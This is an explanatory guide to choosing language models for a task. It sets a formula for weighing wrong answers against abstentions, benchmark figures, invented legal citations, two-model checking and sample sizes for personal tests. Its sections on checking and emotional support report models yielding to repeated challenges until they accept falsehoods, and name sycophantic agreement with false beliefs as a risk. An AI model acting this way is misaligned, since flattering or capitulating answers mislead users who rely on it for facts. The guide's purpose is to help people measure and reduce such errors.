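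The most common errors concerned factual details, such as names and quantities, and the order or timing of events. For most types of error whose positions Li and colleagues measured, the original fact appeared about a fifth to a quarter of the way through the story, and the contradiction appeared, on average, between 34% and 49% of the way through. The gap was widest for contradictions about geography, at 31% of the story's length. Slips in narrative perspective, such as a switch from "I" to "she", usually came soon after the passage they contradicted.

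Li and colleagues also measured next-token uncertainty in two versions of Qwen3 using entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities and low when one dominates. Average entropy was higher in passages with errors than in the whole text, by 12% for the larger model and 19% for the smaller one. High entropy alone doesn't reveal an error, though, because it also occurs where many continuations would work equally well.

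## Choosing a model and settings for a task

A lawyer looking for a precedent and a novelist looking for a plot need different things from a language model. Rankings change every few weeks, so a method for choosing a model stays useful longer than a list of the best ones. The method here is to consider how much harm an error would do, compare models on the test that most resembles the task, and then divide the work so that one model doesn't have to be both the best writer and the most reliable source.

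### Weighing wrong answers against missing ones

Let a correct answer be worth one point, a missing answer nothing, and a wrong answer a loss of k points. The value of a model for a task is then

- Value = share correct − k × share wrong

With k = 1, this is the net score on AA-Omniscience (as a fraction), but the user can choose another k. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, so k is 0. Someone looking up a drug dose could lose far more from a wrong answer than they would gain from a right one, so k is large. One way to estimate k is to ask how sure a colleague would have to be for their answer to be worth hearing. If the threshold is 80%, k is 0.8/0.2, or 4, by the same arithmetic as OpenAI's confidence targets.

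On the current AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives 68.4% correct and 22.1% wrong answers, and Gemini 4 Argon gives 48.3% and 2.2%. They have the same value when

- k = (68.4 − 48.3) / (22.1 − 2.2) = 20.1 / 19.9, or about 1

If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, Argon is the better choice of the two. The older questions give nearly the same result. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model answered 50% of them correctly with a conditional hallucination rate of 15%, which means it got 7.5% of all the older questions wrong. Argon breaks even with both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (63% correct, 19% wrong) when a wrong answer does about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good.

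The newer Gemini 4 Carbon changes which model to choose. According to Artificial Analysis's figures, it answers about 58.6% of questions correctly and 4.6% incorrectly. The next table shows each model's value in points per 100 questions.

| k | Fable 5.1 | Carbon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 42 |
| 10 | −153 | 13 | 26 |

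Fable 5.1 ranks first only when k is below about 0.6. Carbon then leads until k reaches 4 or 5, and Argon leads above that. The exact point where Argon overtakes Carbon is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

Checking the answers lowers k. Suppose finding a fact takes 20 minutes and checking a suggested answer takes five. A correct suggestion saves 15 minutes and a wrong one wastes five, so k is one third. At that k, Fable 5.1 has the highest value. A user who checks everything can therefore reasonably prefer a model that guesses often, provided the checks catch the errors.

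The shares will be different for everyday questions, and the formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are.

### The price of an invented citation

In legal work, k can be large. A correct citation might save a lawyer 15 minutes. If an invented one takes five hours to fix, k is 20. At k = 20, Carbon's value on the AA-Omniscience questions is −33 and Argon's is about 4. When k is above roughly 22, even Argon's unchecked answers do more harm than good.

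This has happened to many lawyers. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks court decisions about material that an AI system made up, typically fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at about 712 at the end of 2025, so it tripled in less than ten months.

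The count doesn't measure how often AI tools invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with these tools. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so fake citations that nobody noticed are missing. Some of the growth may also come from judges paying closer attention and people sending in examples.

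Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a January ruling in which Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that blunders in these briefs waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. So an estimate of k that includes only the user's own losses will be too low.

### Matching the test to the task

As GPT-5's results showed, a model's error rate on one kind of task does little to predict its error rate on another, so the shares in the formula should come from a test that resembles the work.

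Tests differ even within one field. For medicine, Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's HealthBench, in which graders score 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians, and MLCR-AA, in which models reason over long, fragmented medical records. HealthBench is closer to a patient asking about symptoms, and MLCR-AA is closer to an insurer reviewing a claim.

| Task | Measure to compare | Main risk | Suitable setup |
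|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a document | Vectara's rate on its harder set; the document part of FACTS | Details that the document doesn't support | The whole document in the prompt, and a supporting passage for each main point |
| Answering from memory | AA-Omniscience, with the user's own k | A confident guess | Permission to abstain, and search where possible |
| Legal or medical research | HalluHard with search; the Harvey legal test; HealthBench or MLCR-AA | A real source that doesn't support the claim | A cautious model with search, and a person who opens every source |
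| Fiction | Hemingway-bench or Arena; ConStory-Bench for long stories | Clichés, and contradictions within the story | A strong writer, with a list of the story's established facts |
| Brainstorming | NoveltyBench; CREATE if the ideas must be true | The same few typical ideas | One request for a long list, with checks on the ideas worth keeping |
| Emotional support | EQ-Bench 3, and a separate test of sycophancy | Agreement with a false or harmful belief | A warm tone about feelings and a plain one about facts |
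| True stories told vividly | A writing ranking and a document test together | Invented scenes and quotations | Full records, marked gaps, and a check of every claim |

Temperature is missing from the table because it makes little difference within the usual range. The developer's recommended value is a sensible default.

A web search also helps when brainstorming about real subjects. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports on an analysis of 27 chatbots. Their answers draw on a wider range of claims than chatbot answers did three years ago, but even the most varied chatbot covered nearly 19% less than a simple search.

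A model used for emotional support needs to be tested for judgment as well as tone. AA-PersonalityBench grades 30 personality traits and measures how models communicate, regardless of whether they are correct. A model could come across as kind and patient in that test and still tell a distressed user something false.

The highest-ranked model is often more than a task needs. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, compared with a median time of about 13 minutes for comparable models. Those tasks are long and difficult, and a letter or a summary costs far less. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that for most purposes Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than the less expensive Claude Opus 5.5. The Open Data Institute, a research organization, tested 11 models on questions about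 British public services and found that small models as well as big ones "can do the job".

### Drafting with one model and checking with another

Someone writing the biography of a local doctor wants lively prose and true statements, and needn't get both from the same model. The work could go like this:

1. A person gathers the records, lists the facts with a source for each, and marks what nobody knows.
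2. A model that writes well drafts the text from that list.
3. A second model, in a separate conversation, splits the draft into single claims and looks for each one in the records.
4. A person checks the names, numbers and quotations, and every claim that the second model couldn't find.
5. After the last round of editing, a program compares each quotation with the original, word for word.

The last step guards against altered quotations like those in Rosenbaum's book. An ordinary text search can find them without any language model.

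Checking of this kind helps but misses a lot. In Luo and colleagues' study, an average of one claim in five was still unsupported after GPT-5's edits, and Li and colleagues' checker found only 55% of the planted contradictions.

Suppose a draft contains 50 claims, five of them false, and a checker flags about three of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones, or four or five. Deleting everything it flags would remove more true claims than false ones and leave about two false claims in the text. A person should therefore check each flagged claim before cutting it and spot-check the rest.

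A second model that checks the first one's answer from memory may make the same mistake, especially if the mistake is a popular misconception that both learned from similar text. Choosing a model from a different company reduces that risk somewhat. Giving the second model the records reduces it much more, because it can then compare the answer with them instead of relying on recall.

Asking the same model "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check its answer. UNESCO and University College London tested fifteen models by getting correct answers about climate change and then disputing them. Under repeated pressure, every model eventually accepted something false, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026). That doesn't mean every answer changed. When a model changes its answer after a challenge, it may be correcting an error or merely agreeing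 with the user, and the user can't tell which from the new answer alone. Asking for the passage that supports the claim is more useful, because the user can read it.

### Search, permission to abstain and limited warmth

Search has the largest measured benefit of any setting for factual work. It halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in HalluHard, but many errors remained, and specialist tools make errors too. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The library also describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

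A model that searches the web can also find the wrong pages or misreport the right ones. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity routinely misrepresented news content when answering questions about the news, in every language and country tested. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) still got misinformation from several models when it asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published its own articles about them. A correct article on the web therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it.

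A prompt can give a model permission to abstain in one sentence, such as a request to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Without it, models tend to answer anyway. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that chatbots in the Open Data Institute's tests rarely said they didn't know and attempted every query, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong.

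The instruction can't make up for a poor choice of model, though. All the models on AA-Omniscience receive a similar instruction, yet Fable 5.1 guesses far more readily than Argon. For questions where errors have serious consequences, switching models can help far more than rewording the prompt. The instruction has no purpose in a prompt for fiction, since the model is supposed to invent.

Warmth belongs in the parts of a conversation that concern feelings. Shi and colleagues protected accuracy with prompts that limited warmth to those parts, though one model became too cold. A user writing to a grieving friend could first get the facts in a plain conversation, then ask for a kind letter that includes them. That way, the factual question contains no emotional wording that might distort the answer.

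### The same question, asked again

A program draws each token at random, so one good answer doesn't show that the next will be good. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* presents the first results of a benchmark in which the charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They assessed factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility, and consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and to different wordings.

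Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods connected with the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current, or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Answers may change from day to day by chance, but also because companies update their models without much notice or because a search returns different pages.

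Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on much easier questions, several times each. Most people can answer its 544 questions, which come in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be right on every try across a whole family of questions, the same five passed 80.5% to 92.4% of the families. They reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could solve the problems but did not do so every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

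Those failure rates are higher than a typical user would see with easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the rates are less of a concern for someone who works only with text.

An important question is worth asking several times, each time in a new conversation. If the answers differ, as they did when OpenAI's researchers asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, the model is probably guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A model that gives a wrong answer on 10% of tries has only a 41% chance of being wrong at least once in five tries, and a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time.

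### A small test on one's own tasks

No public benchmark contains a particular user's documents, style or clients, so anyone who relies on a model regularly should test it on their own work. Past tasks with known answers are the best material:

1. Choose tasks at random from past work, including ones where the right response is "I don't know".
2. Give each model the same prompts, with the search, effort and system prompt that it would have in real use.
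3. Hide the models' names and mark each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.
4. Put the shares into the value formula, with a k chosen before seeing the results.

Most informal tests are too small. A model that gets 10% of tasks wrong will complete 20 in a row without an error 12% of the time. The chance of an error-free run doesn't fall below 5% until the test has 29 tasks.

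A user needs to test a model on about 160 tasks to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. If the user rejects any model that makes 13 or more errors on those tasks, they will reject a model with a true error rate of 5% about 6% of the time and one with a true rate of 10% about 82% of the time.

Comparing two models takes more, because chance affects both results. For true error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks for each model is roughly

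- n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With failure rates of 5% and 10%, n is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. Using the same tasks for both models can reduce n. If both fail on the same 4% of tasks, so that one fails alone on 1% and the other on 6%, about 220 shared tasks are enough.

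Treating each claim in a long answer as independent overstates the sample size, because errors in the same answer tend to occur together. If a model knows little about one person, for example, many of the claims in its biography of that person will be wrong. Twenty biographies with 30 claims each provide 600 claims, but with a modest correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same biography, they give only as much information as 600 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 154, independent claims.

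For writing quality, the user can read pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which and pick the better one. The number of pairs depends on how strong the preference is:

| True preference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | about 47 |
| 60% to 40% | about 194 |
| 55% to 45% | about 780 |

The last row is about the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 on Arena's creative-writing board. Someone who sees no difference after 50 pairs may still be missing a modest one, but price, speed or error rate is then a better reason to choose. The saved tasks remain useful when a company replaces its model, because one release can greatly change how often a model guesses.
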